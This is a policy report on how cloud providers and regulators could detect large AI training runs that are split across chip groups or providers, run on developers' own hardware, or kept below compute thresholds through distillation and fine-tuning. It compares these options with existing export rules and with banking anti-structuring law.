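Seferis and Fist based their argument about scale on experiments that used only a few dozen chips to train models of up to one billion parameters. Covenant-72B has 72 times as many parameters as the largest of those models, which weakens the argument. But a training run would still need about 21 times as much compute as Covenant-72B to reach the European threshold, and about 210 times as much to reach the American one.

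Some evidence suggests the method would be no less effective for larger models. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) reports that DiLoCo's performance improves predictably with scale, and *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports the same for the newer version. However, the controlled comparisons in the 2026 work stop at 9 billion parameters. Covenant-72B shows that a much larger run is possible, but without an otherwise identical model trained conventionally for comparison, it can't show how much the method reduces quality.

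The number of groups also affects the model's quality. In Google's tests, a small model trained by 16 groups was slightly worse than one trained by eight, although the researchers expect larger models and more data to reduce the difference. The evidence that this method trains good models is therefore strongest for a modest number of groups. At frontier scale, those groups would have to be large, which would make them easy to notice.

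In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes from a simulation that training spread over ordinary internet connections could exceed current legal thresholds, but would cost much more than training in one place. The simulation relies on assumptions extrapolated from smaller experiments.

### Limits on traffic between groups of chips

A provider or regulator could limit how much data groups of chips can exchange, instead of trying to recognise suspicious traffic. The aim would be to let customers run finished models while making it impractical to train a large one across several groups. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) studied this as a way for developers to prove to a foreign government or a regulator that they were not training new models.

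The idea relies on training requiring far more communication than inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that conventional training of a model with 671 billion parameters requires each group of chips to exchange about 10^11 bytes per second. A group of 72 chips answering questions with the same model needs about 10^6 bytes per second, because it only has to receive questions and send answers, and doesn't need to communicate with other copies of the model.

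Researchers tested this on two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Conventional training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while answering text questions sent about 10 kilobytes per second. The researchers proposed a limit of 1 megabyte per second. When they switched to DiLoCo, with the servers exchanging data every 500 steps, total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Their monitor still flagged the run because each exchange caused a spike of 150 to 200 megabytes per second.

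That was a basic version of DiLoCo, without the strong compression used for Covenant-72B. A participant in Covenant-72B would still have exceeded the limit, since it sent an estimated average of about 1.6 megabytes per second, not counting the data it received. The setup in the last row of the traffic table would not exceed the limit. If training with that little communication worked, the limit would have to be several times lower to detect it.

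A lower limit would affect more legitimate users. In the same tests, a service that generated one image every two seconds reached about 700 kilobytes per second between servers. If it kept that rate for 100 days, it would move 6 terabytes, three times as much as the hidden training run in the last row. Sarbakysh and Moskvin would let an operator negotiate a higher limit if its service needed one, but each exception would also allow more hidden training.

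Loading a model with 70 billion parameters, which takes up 140 gigabytes, would take about 39 hours even at 1 megabyte per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing occasional bursts of faster transfer, or having customers load models through a server that checks them first. An operator that changed its models often would have to do this each time.

The groups would also have to be large enough for the work done inside them. Commercial services may spread one model over dozens or hundreds of chips that communicate constantly, and a limit that fell between those chips would slow the service or stop it working. Scientific simulations often need fast connections too, but the tests did not include any. Customers that train large models lawfully could not work under the limit at all, so a provider would need separate machines for them.

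The limit would not stop every kind of training that counts towards the law's compute threshold. Reinforcement learning, which California counts, needs little communication between groups because much of it is inference. A group could also train a model without sending anything outside the group, if the model is small enough to fit within it.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran their monitoring software on the servers they were checking, and they say a dishonest operator could easily falsify the software's reports. A cloud provider could avoid this problem by measuring and limiting traffic at its own network switches. It could offer a cluster with these limits to customers who say they only run finished models, who could then support that claim without showing the provider their code or data.

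## Can providers detect a run split among several companies?

Cloud providers could probably detect a run split among several companies if they all reported their large customers to one central body, but no law in force seems to require this. Acting alone, each provider sees only its own share of the work. An American export rule that took effect in November 2026 adds up computing capacity across linked data centres, but it covers only customers with ties to China and certain other countries, and it limits their capacity without measuring their training.

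### What one provider cannot know

Suppose the developer in the earlier example runs each of its three jobs of 4 × 10^25 FLOP with a different provider. Each provider sees a very large customer, but none sees the total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Each provider's records would look the same if the customer had trained one lawful model of 4 × 10^25 FLOP and stopped.

The second provider might notice several terabytes of data arriving just before the job began, which would suggest that the customer had brought a partly trained model. But a model file stays the same size throughout training, because its size depends on the number of parameters. The provider therefore couldn't tell from its size whether the earlier training had used 10^23 operations or 10^26.

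If the jobs ran in parallel, each provider could record how much data left its network and which addresses received it, but not what the machines at those addresses were doing. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* therefore predicts that parallel splitting will be hard to detect unless providers share information, and Ansari repeats that judgement.

### Adding up the shares at a central body

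The proposed remedy has four steps:

1. Each provider reports customers whose computing use passes a level well below the legal threshold. The limit of 10^24 operations that Seferis and Fist suggest for single jobs could serve as that level when the threshold is 10^26.
2. The provider verifies who the customer is and who owns or controls it.
3. A central body matches reports from different providers that concern the same customer or owner.
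4. The central body adds up the compute and starts an inspection if the total reaches the threshold.

For the three-part run, the central body might receive these reports:

| Reported by | Customer | Ultimate owner | Period | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | Company 1 | Developer X | January to April | 4 × 10^25 |
| Provider B | Company 2 | Developer X | May to August | 4 × 10^25 |
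| Provider C | Company 3 | Developer X | September to December | 4 × 10^25 |

If the central body matched reports by owner instead of by customer, it would find one developer above the American threshold instead of three companies below it. With monthly reports, the developer's total would pass 10^26 around the end of October, about halfway through the third job, so an inspector could act before the training finished.

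Rahman and Tajdari point out that detecting a run split among providers depends on each one recognising training on its own chips. If Provider B mistook its share of the run for a weather simulation and didn't report it, the reported total would be 8 × 10^25 and nobody would investigate. If providers reported every large job, whatever it appeared to be, they would avoid this mistake but would also report many customers who are not training anything.

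Heim and colleagues mention an option that would better protect customers' privacy, in which providers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. It is poorly suited to detecting split runs, because when a run is cleanly split, no single provider has grounds for suspicion until someone has added up the parts.

### What each report would have to contain

Seferis and Fist do not set out a reporting form. To apply their second algorithm across companies, though, the central body would need at least:

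- the identity of the customer, its owners and anyone for whom it is renting the chips
- the type and number of chips, with start and end dates, including time the customer has booked but not yet used
- the estimated number of operations, and the most the chips could have performed
- the customer's stated purpose and the provider's own classification of the work
- the amount of data exchanged with machines at other providers, and when

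The last item would matter most if the identity checks failed. Suppose Provider A records 200 terabytes leaving for an address at Provider B, and Provider B records the same amount arriving for one of its customers. The central body could then connect the two jobs, whatever names the customers had given. This wouldn't prove that the jobs were training one model, but it would justify asking whether they were. The central body might miss the connection if the customers had disguised the addresses.

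None of this requires access to the customer's code, training data or model. Seferis and Fist expect the political agreement to be harder than the engineering.

### Matching customers without exposing them

Such reports would still contain trade secrets. The date a developer rents 20,000 chips may reveal when it will release its next model, and some cloud providers, including Google, train competing models.

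Seferis and Fist suggest that reports identify customers by codes instead of legal names. Providers would put each customer's official registration number through the same scrambling function, using a secret key that the central body does not have. The same company would always get the same code, so the central body could add up the reports for each code and ask for a name only when a total was too high. Company registers are public, so without the secret key, anyone could scramble every number in a register and see which codes matched.

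This method finds only exact matches. Two subsidiaries of one developer have different registration numbers and would get different codes, so each report would also need a code for the ultimate owner. The Legal Entity Identifier could provide a common number. It is a 20-character code that financial regulators introduced after the 2008 crisis, and its register also records the parents of many companies.

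Heim and colleagues call for providers to exchange information privately, but do not specify how this would work. One existing technique, secure multi-party computation, can produce a total without revealing the figures behind it. In a simple version, each of three providers splits its figure for a customer identified by a code into three random-looking numbers that add up to it. It keeps one and sends one to each of the others. Each provider then adds up the three numbers it holds and publishes the result. The published results add up to the customer's total, although no provider has seen another's figure. With only two providers, each could work out the other's figure by subtracting its own from the total.

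These precautions also matter for competition law. American and European law limits what rivals can tell each other about their customers, prices and spare capacity, because such exchanges can help them avoid competing. Heim and colleagues warn that sharing details of training runs could raise antitrust problems. The risk seems lower if providers report to a public body that tells them nothing about each other, and lower still if a statute requires the reports.

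Heim and colleagues expect the wider effect on competition to be small, because the rules would apply only to providers with large AI clusters and to customers spending tens of millions of dollars or more. But they warn that compliance costs could keep smaller cloud companies out of the market. A reporting level as low as 10^24 operations would make that more likely, since many more providers can supply that much computing.

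### The customer behind the customer

A provider can match companies by owner only if it knows who owns them. Resellers and other intermediaries make this harder, because the provider's direct customer may be renting chips for someone else.

Recent trade in restricted chips shows how a check can miss the real user. American export rules stopped companies based in China from buying Nvidia's most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent the same chips lawfully in other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Shanghai start-up INF Tech gained access to about 2,300 such chips through rented servers in Indonesia, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation relayed in Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*. The deal was reportedly worth up to $100 million, and the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its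 Chinese customer.

The operator evidently knew whom it was serving, so no cloud provider was deceived by a false identity. The check failed because it covered the company that bought the hardware, not the one that would use it. A reporting scheme for training compute could fail the same way. If a developer rented from three resellers, the resellers' providers would report three different customers, each with a genuine name and owners.

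Companies also sometimes use false identities on a large scale, as shown by the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic traced to Chinese developers. A false identity would be harder to maintain when renting thousands of chips. Each job in the three-part run takes about 28 million chip-hours, which would cost $56 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. A new company with no staff, products or known investors would attract attention if it placed such an order. Heim and colleagues similarly argue that so few customers rent at this scale that providers can investigate each one thoroughly. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposes adding investigations and spot checks by a government team.

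### Would evasion take more than ten providers?

Heim and colleagues argue that a well-chosen compute threshold would itself discourage splitting. A new generation of models generally needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is slightly above what current models use, they reason, a developer would have to divide the next generation among more than ten providers to keep every share below it. It would be difficult to find that many providers with enough chips, and even harder to do so unnoticed.

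The number of providers needed depends on how far the run exceeds the threshold. The table gives the smallest number that would keep every share below a given limit, assuming the run is split equally and the developer has one account with each provider.

| Size of the run | Limit of 10^26 | Limit of 10^25 | Limit of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 2 | 13 | 121 |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | 2 | 16 | 151 |
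| 3 × 10^26 | 4 | 31 | 301 |
| 10^27 | 11 | 101 | 1,001 |

The argument therefore holds for a run ten times the threshold (the bottom row), but a run 1.5 times the threshold could be split between just two providers. The claim is slightly too strong even for the next generation of models. If the threshold were 20% above the compute of current models, a model with ten times their compute would use about 8.3 times the threshold, so nine providers would be enough.

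As frontier runs grow further beyond a fixed threshold, developers need to split them among more providers to hide them. But over time, more developers also become able to train models just above the threshold, where splitting is easiest.

A low reporting level would make it much harder to hide a run by splitting it among providers. If every provider reported customers who reached 10^24 operations, a developer would need 121 providers to keep even the smallest run in the table out of the reports. For this to work, providers would have to add up the operations in each customer's jobs over a period at least as long as a training run.

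A threshold of 10^24 operations would also put more innocent customers on the list. That much computation takes about 290 of the chips in the earlier examples, running for 100 days at 40% utilisation. Many companies that will never approach the American threshold rent that much.

### How many companies can rent out large clusters?

Seferis and Fist put the number of frontier cloud providers below ten. Their algorithms depend little on the exact number, but the argument about ten providers relies heavily on it because that argument requires suitable providers to be scarce.

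The number of chips each provider has to supply depends on how the developer splits the run. Completing 1.2 × 10^26 operations in 100 days takes about 35,000 chips running at once. If the developer uses providers one after another, each still has to supply all 35,000. If two providers run equal shares in parallel, each supplies about 17,000, and with 13 providers, each supplies about 2,700.

There seems to be no complete public list of companies that can rent out clusters of these sizes, but a rough count gives twelve plausible candidates. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all rent out very large clusters, as do specialised AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda and Nebius. The Chinese candidates are Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and ByteDance. Some of the twelve might not have 17,000 chips free for a new customer, but "fewer than ten" now looks too low except for the largest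 single clusters.

The Indonesian deal suggests that the number is higher still for smaller shares. Its chips were Nvidia GB200s, which are newer than the H100 and have about 2.5 times its peak speed. At 40% utilisation, 2,300 of them could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, which is twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one. An operator that few people would consider a frontier cloud provider could therefore have supplied a sixth of the 1.2 × 10^26 run.

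Ansari cites a broader objection by Mueller, who calls AI compute "just distributed computing" and argues that governing it would require unrealistic control over the world's computing infrastructure. This would be a strong argument against a scheme that tried to track every chip, but a reporting scheme can ignore providers so small that a developer would need an impractical number of them. The size below which it can ignore providers has to fall as chips get faster, so the scheme would need to cover more companies over time.

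### How banks handle the same problem

The US Bank Secrecy Act and related laws have dealt with split transactions for decades. The table compares their main tools with what exists for cloud computing.

| Banking rule | Nearest counterpart in cloud computing |
|---|---|
| Banks report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day | No general duty to report a customer's compute |
| Banks add up a person's cash transactions for the day if they know about them | The November 2026 export rule adds up capacity across linked data centres, for certain foreign customers |
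| Banks identify customers and the main owners of companies | The same rule calls for ownership checks, to find customers tied to listed countries |
| Banks report suspicious activity | A bill in Congress would let cloud providers report suspected misuse voluntarily |
| Banks may share information about suspected money laundering | No equivalent scheme for training compute |
| Splitting a transaction to avoid a report is a crime | No equivalent offence |

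The $10,000 rule alone does not catch someone who spreads cash among banks. A person who deposits $6,000 in each of three unconnected banks on the same day triggers no cash report, because each bank counts only its own transactions. Banks and investigators have to rely on suspicion, shared information and the structuring offence. A central body that totalled compute across companies would therefore go further than the cash-reporting system. It could also be easier to run, because the United States has thousands of banks, while far fewer cloud companies have large AI clusters.

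Compute also can't always be added up the way money can. Three deposits of $6,000 always total $18,000, but three training jobs count together only if they contributed to the same model.

Suspicious-activity reports may be the most useful idea to borrow from banking. A bank must file one when it suspects that a customer is structuring transactions, even if it can't prove where the money came from. It must not tell the customer, and the law protects it from being sued for reporting. A cloud provider could do the same if a customer arrived with a large, partly trained model, refused to say where the model came from and left just before its computing use reached a reporting limit.

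American law punishes structuring, which means splitting cash transactions to avoid a report, even if the money was earned honestly. The California and New York AI laws have no equivalent offence. A developer that splits a training run breaks them only if it fails to meet the duties triggered by the run's total compute, so the authorities first have to establish that total. An offence based on the purpose of the splitting could apply even if they had reconstructed only part of the run. It would have to require proof of intent, because many splits are innocent.

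### What the law requires of cloud providers

The US came close to a general identity check in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed rules under Executive Order 14110 and an earlier order on cyberattacks. According to Heim and colleagues, the rules would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of all foreign customers and the people who ultimately own or control them. Critics, including a government advisory committee on telecommunications, said the checks would do little against cyberattacks while harming privacy and making American providers less competitive.

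The rules were unfinished when President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110. Even if finished, they would not have covered American customers. American developers were to report their own training instead.

Congress has concentrated on foreign access to restricted chips rather than on split training runs. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The bill would let Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulate access to controlled chips over a network as it regulates exports of the chips themselves. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access to include negligent as well as deliberate use by a foreign person. Senators McCormick and Wyden introduced a Senate version in December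 2025. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* criticises that version for defining cloud services too narrowly. The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026).

BIS acted before Congress had finished, and its rule on remote access took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will give certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another listed country. The limit equals about 750 H100 chips, according to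 a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

That is close to the speed limit of about 900 chips in Seferis and Fist's method. A company just below that limit would need more than four years to reach 10^26 operations at peak speed, and more than ten years at 40% utilisation. At 40% utilisation, it could still pass the European threshold of 10^25 operations in about 13 months.

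The rule directly addresses splitting by applying its limit to the combined capacity of "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads, and by including access through intermediaries. The exporter is expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead.

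But the rule depends on what each company knows. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a company can't ignore obvious signs. Two unconnected data centre operators that each rented 500 chips to different subsidiaries of the same company might still have no reason to think the rentals were linked. The rule does not set up a central body to compare their records.

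Its legal basis is also open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that its export regulations did not cover selling computing capacity as a service, and had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. BIS now says its 2023 rules already covered the practice. Congress may settle the matter. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that, as of early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act, which includes remote-access provisions, to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the bill.

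None of these export measures would reveal an American or European developer that split a run among American providers. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would let providers report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), but it too concentrates on foreign adversaries. The threshold laws do not fill this gap, because they impose duties on developers, not cloud providers. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024, SB 1047, that would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing to train a covered model, but the governor vetoed it.

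### Providers in other countries

A central body can add up only the reports it receives. If Provider C in the three-part run were in a country outside the scheme, the other two reports would come to 8 × 10^25 operations, 20% below the American threshold. The body could allow for missing reports by making enquiries when the reported total reaches, say, half the threshold. That would catch this run but also subject more developers to enquiries when their models were lawfully below the limit.

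Heim and colleagues warn that if one country acted alone, customers and cloud companies might move to places with weaker rules. They suggest an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards against money laundering. But governments have stronger shared reasons to fight organised crime than to supervise AI training, and some might advertise light regulation to attract data centres. Governments would also worry about espionage, since Chinese law obliges companies to assist the country's intelligence services and the US government can order American cloud companies to hand over data.

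Some countries have begun to collect relevant information for their own purposes. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Such figures could help a central body notice a provider with many chips that filed no reports, though they would not identify the provider's customers.

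Heim and colleagues also consider restricting exports of advanced chips to countries that do not take part, much as access to the American banking system depends on meeting anti-money-laundering standards. This would give governments a strong reason to join as long as the United States and its allies control the production of the best chips. It could also hurt American chip makers and encourage excluded countries to develop their own chips.

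## Which training would cloud monitoring miss altogether?

Cloud monitoring would miss training on computers that developers own, which may be around half of all frontier training. A developer that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in its own data centre and doesn't report it breaks the law, but no cloud provider has any record of the work. Monitoring would also overlook capable models that took little compute to train. Training a similarly capable model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP usually breaks no law, and the cloud provider may have accurate records that give no cause for concern.

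### Training on the developer's own hardware

The proposal by Heim and colleagues to govern AI through cloud providers depends on developers renting their chips, so it would miss training on chips that developers own. Renting is much cheaper for most companies. Buying the 29,000 chips that could reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would cost about $870 million at an assumed $30,000 each, before buildings and power. Renting them for those 100 days would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. But a company that trains one large model after another can keep its own chips busy for years, and the largest developers have bought or built their own.

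There seems to be no public figure for the share of frontier training that runs on developers' own hardware. The arrangements that five leading American developers had made public by 2025 give a rough idea:

| Developer | Main training hardware | Would an outside cloud provider see the training? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Its own chips and data centres | No |
| Meta | Mostly its own data centres | Only the part it rents |
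| xAI | Its own cluster in Memphis | No |
| OpenAI | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others | Yes, but Microsoft is a large shareholder |
| Anthropic | Rented mainly from Amazon and Google | Yes, but both have invested in Anthropic |

Three of the five train mainly on their own hardware. That would be 60% of the total compute if all five used the same amount, but they don't, so "around half" is only a guess. Including training done with cloud providers that have invested in their customers would bring the share to well over half.

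Those investments are a smaller problem for monitoring than developers owning their hardware. Amazon can see how many chips Anthropic rents, just as it can for any other customer, but a provider may not want to report a customer whose success it profits from. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) finds that a few companies dominate both AI infrastructure and AI models. It warns that this concentration may increase through circular financing, where, for example, a cloud provider invests in a developer that then spends the money on the provider's computers. A legal duty to report, with penalties for leaving a customer out, would help overcome a provider's reluctance. When the developer owns the hardware, there is no second company to put under such a duty.

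A government could instead require every owner of a large cluster to report it, whoever uses it, as Executive Order 14110 briefly did, but the owner would then be reporting on itself. Erben and colleagues suggest making such reports harder to falsify by asking developers for two estimates of their training compute, one based on chips and hours and the other on parameters and tokens. For 23 models with enough published information to calculate both, the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A much larger difference would justify asking questions. But a developer that ran its own data centre would supply all the numbers for both estimates, and could choose numbers that agreed.

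The companies in the table are also the least likely to hide that they train large models, since they advertise it. For these companies, a regulator would lack evidence of how much compute a particular model used. An unknown developer with its own hardware would be harder to monitor, because the regulator would first have to find the hardware.

### Finding data centres that nobody declared

In Baker and colleagues' framework, inspectors must account for all the work done in data centres they know about and, as a separate task, establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips. Power sensors and network taps help with the first task, but inspectors can't install them in a building they haven't found.

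A register of chips or clusters would narrow the search. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators keep a database of large clusters, with their sizes and owners, and treat those owners as possible developers of models above the threshold. A company listed with 100,000 chips, for example, could perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days at 40% utilisation. But the database, like a billing record, would show only that the company was able to train such a model.

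MIRI, which wants an international agreement to halt the development of superhuman AI, proposes a much stricter register that would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. In April 2026 it added a limit on total chip memory to catch networks of small clusters. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about 500 years to perform 10^26 operations, so a regulator enforcing the current thresholds could register only much larger clusters. A register of new sales would also miss every chip already sold. MIRI wants governments to locate and track most existing AI chips when the agreement begins, so that few remain for a secret project.

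Electricity use is harder to hide than chips. With cooling and other equipment, 29,000 H100-generation chips draw roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. An electricity company would know about a connection that size unless the developer generated its own power. Monthly consumption figures would not distinguish training from other heavy computing. More frequent readings might, because the detector that Kimpson and colleagues simulated works best when one job uses most of a building's AI power, which is more likely in a developer's own data centre than in a cloud provider's shared one.

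Satellite images can show a building's size, its cooling equipment and the power lines leading to it, but not which chips are inside or what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and other open-source information as a less robust supplement to their main methods.

Three of those main methods depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. None needs new technology, and all three could uncover either a hidden building or a false declaration about a known one. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use but don't know how well they would work, which depends on how many people know about the training and how loyal those people are. The success of interviews depends on how well staff can lie. Intelligence agencies can act without the other side's consent, though they may be unable to share their evidence.

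A large training run involves researchers, technicians, suppliers and accountants, but many of them might not know that anything was wrong. A technician who replaces failed chips has no reason to know a model's total compute, or whether the company has reported it. The most useful whistleblower would have seen both the training records and the report to the regulator. California's SB 53 already protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report that a frontier developer has violated the act.

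Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors may presume a violation when a country won't cooperate, and that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a violation. The same rule could apply to a company that wouldn't explain what a registered cluster had been doing for six months.

### Models that need less compute

None of these methods would help if the training were too small for the law to count. A developer can get more capability from each operation in at least four ways, and the law treats them differently:

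| Source of capability | Does EU law count the compute? | Do California and New York count it? | What could a cloud provider see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Only the operations actually used | Same | A smaller training job |
| Starting from a published model | A modifier becomes responsible if it uses more than about a third of the original compute | Unclear if another company trained the original | A short training job that loads a large file |
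| Learning from another model's answers | Yes for training on them, and for generating them in-house | Yes for training on them; the laws don't mention generating them | A small training job |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes, by name | Training mixed with apparent inference |

The simplest case is training that better algorithms have brought below a compute threshold. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP today would take 4 × 10^25 next year, the size of a single job in the earlier example, so a developer that waited a year would not need to split its training. After three years, the same capability would take about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the European threshold.

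DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese developer released in December 2024, was already below that threshold. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the rule of thumb. Erben and colleagues cite it as an example of capability becoming cheaper.

Legislators could lower the thresholds as algorithms improve, but Erben and colleagues recommend this only as a last resort because it would cover many older and weaker models. Even at 10^25 FLOP, their forecasts of how many models regulators would face ranged from 25 to 2,007 for dates between August 2025 and August 2026.

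### Starting from a published model

Some developers publish the parameters of their models, so others can skip the first and largest stage of training. Improving such a model can take very little compute. In one study that Erben and colleagues cite, extra training on high-quality synthetic data raised a small model's score on a test of school mathematics from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of the compute of the original training.

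Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, a large model it published in 2024, and 2% of that would be 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP. About 220 chips could do that in 100 days at 40% utilisation. A provider could recognise the work as training and might notice that it began by loading a very large file. But the job would fall below even the limit of 10^24 operations that Seferis and Fist suggest for individual jobs.

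The Commission's rough criterion of a third allows much more than this. A third of Llama 3.1's compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could therefore use more compute than the European threshold to improve the model without becoming responsible for the result under that criterion. The American laws don't make clear whether a company that only fine-tunes someone else's model counts as having trained a frontier model.

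The most serious weakness of compute thresholds may be that developers can improve existing models with little compute. Erben and colleagues write that compute-based governance would no longer work if developers did only this and stopped training larger base models. In 2025 they saw no sign of such a shift, because training compute was still growing four- to five-fold a year. Small models that did well on one kind of test also seemed to reason less flexibly across subjects, which suggests that low-compute improvements can't fully replace a large first stage of training.

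### Learning from another model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the output of another, usually more capable, model. Developers routinely use this to improve small models. It becomes adversarial when a developer copies a model against the wishes of the competitor that made it. CNAS describes adversarial distillation as one way Chinese developers make up for a shortage of computing power, alongside smuggling chips, renting them abroad and industrial espionage.

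The training can take very little compute. Ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each make up about 40 gigabytes of text. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on that text once takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which 100 chips could finish in under two days. The developer still needs to start with a reasonably capable model, but it could have downloaded that model or trained it openly below the threshold.

The developer's cloud provider would see a short, ordinary training job. The company that supplied the answers would see much more, since it receives every question, but stopping the questions is difficult. According to Just Security, when Anthropic banned the fraudulent accounts it had traced to Chinese developers, new ones replaced them within hours. Just Security also warns that a distilled model can keep much of the original's ability while losing some of its safeguards.

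How much distillation contributes to the strongest Chinese models is disputed. Anthropic argues that distillation and evasion of export controls have allowed Chinese AI to stay close behind the frontier. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and wants tighter controls on them, so independent evidence would be more convincing.

The EU AI Act is only partly clear about which compute counts towards training. One of its recitals, which explain how to read the articles, lists "synthetic data generation" among the activities that count. A developer that generates training data with its own models would therefore have to include that compute. The recital doesn't specify whether the developer must also include the compute used when a competitor's computers produce the answers it trains on, or any of the compute that trained the competitor's model.

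Erben and colleagues propose a test that would settle many of these cases. Compute would count if it updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. Using a larger model to grade each of the new model's predictions during training would count, because the grades would be of little use to anyone else, but generating a set of answers that any developer could reuse would not. The test would therefore leave out most adversarial distillation, since the stolen answers are reusable text.

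### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, much of the compute can go into generating attempts at a task, which looks like inference but should still count as training. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. Generation therefore accounts for a quarter of the compute if the model learns from every attempt, and nearly three-quarters if it learns from one in eight. An extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, the system that taught itself the board game Go in 2017. According to Erben and colleagues, choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, 540 times the 10^11 FLOP used to train on that move.

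This could change whether a model appears to exceed the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, and three-quarters of the reinforcement learning compute goes to generating attempts. The total is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but a provider whose classifier didn't recognise generating attempts as training would count only 9 × 10^25, just below the American threshold.

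Under the most natural reading of the California and New York laws, the attempts count. The European recital covers activities intended to improve a model's capabilities before release, so they should count there too. Erben and colleagues would count them because the attempts depend on the model's current state, but would let developers leave minor techniques out of detailed tracking if those techniques together used less than 20% of the total. All the later training of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about that share.

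A provider could do better here without a change in the law. The machines that generate attempts need regular copies of the updated model, and they send their attempts back to the machines that train it. An ordinary inference service normally keeps the same model for much longer and sends its answers to users. A provider that grouped machines by their traffic could count the generating and training machines as one job, though nobody seems to have tested this on reinforcement learning.

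### How developers might respond to monitoring

A developer can choose among these options with the monitoring system in mind, so researchers can model monitoring using game theory, the study of decisions that depend on what others do. *Strategies and Detection Gaps in a Game-Theoretic Model of Compute Governance* (Moon and colleagues, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, presents such a model and finds that monitoring based only on operation counts may miss capable models.

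A much simpler game with invented numbers shows how this could happen. A regulator decides how closely to monitor large training runs, and a developer then picks the cheapest of three options:

| Developer's choice | Cost if the regulator catches 10% of hidden runs | Cost if it catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Train a large model and report it | $10 million | $10 million |
| Train a large model and hide it | $7 million | $27 million |
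| Train a smaller model by more efficient methods | $8 million | $8 million |

Suppose reporting a large training run would cost a developer $10 million in staff time and delays. Hiding the run would cost $2 million, plus the risk of a $50 million penalty. The developer could instead train a smaller, slightly weaker model that the law doesn't cover, and lose $8 million in sales. With weak monitoring, it hides the large run. With better monitoring, it switches to the smaller model and still reports nothing. It would report the large run only if the smaller model cost it more than $10 million, or if the law also covered capable small models.

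The smaller model is likely to become more attractive over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026), another RAND study, models developers and other actors as comparing the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. Once someone has demonstrated a capability, that cost tends to fall, so more actors find it worth acquiring. The gap between the number who want it and the number a government will tolerate therefore grows. These models show what follows from their assumptions about costs and motives, but they can't show how many developers would behave this way.

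### Why a partial monitor could still be useful

A monitor can help enforce a rule about large training runs without finding every capable model. In the game above, a developer that switches to the smaller model obeys the law and gives up the larger model, which it would have trained in secret if there were no monitor.

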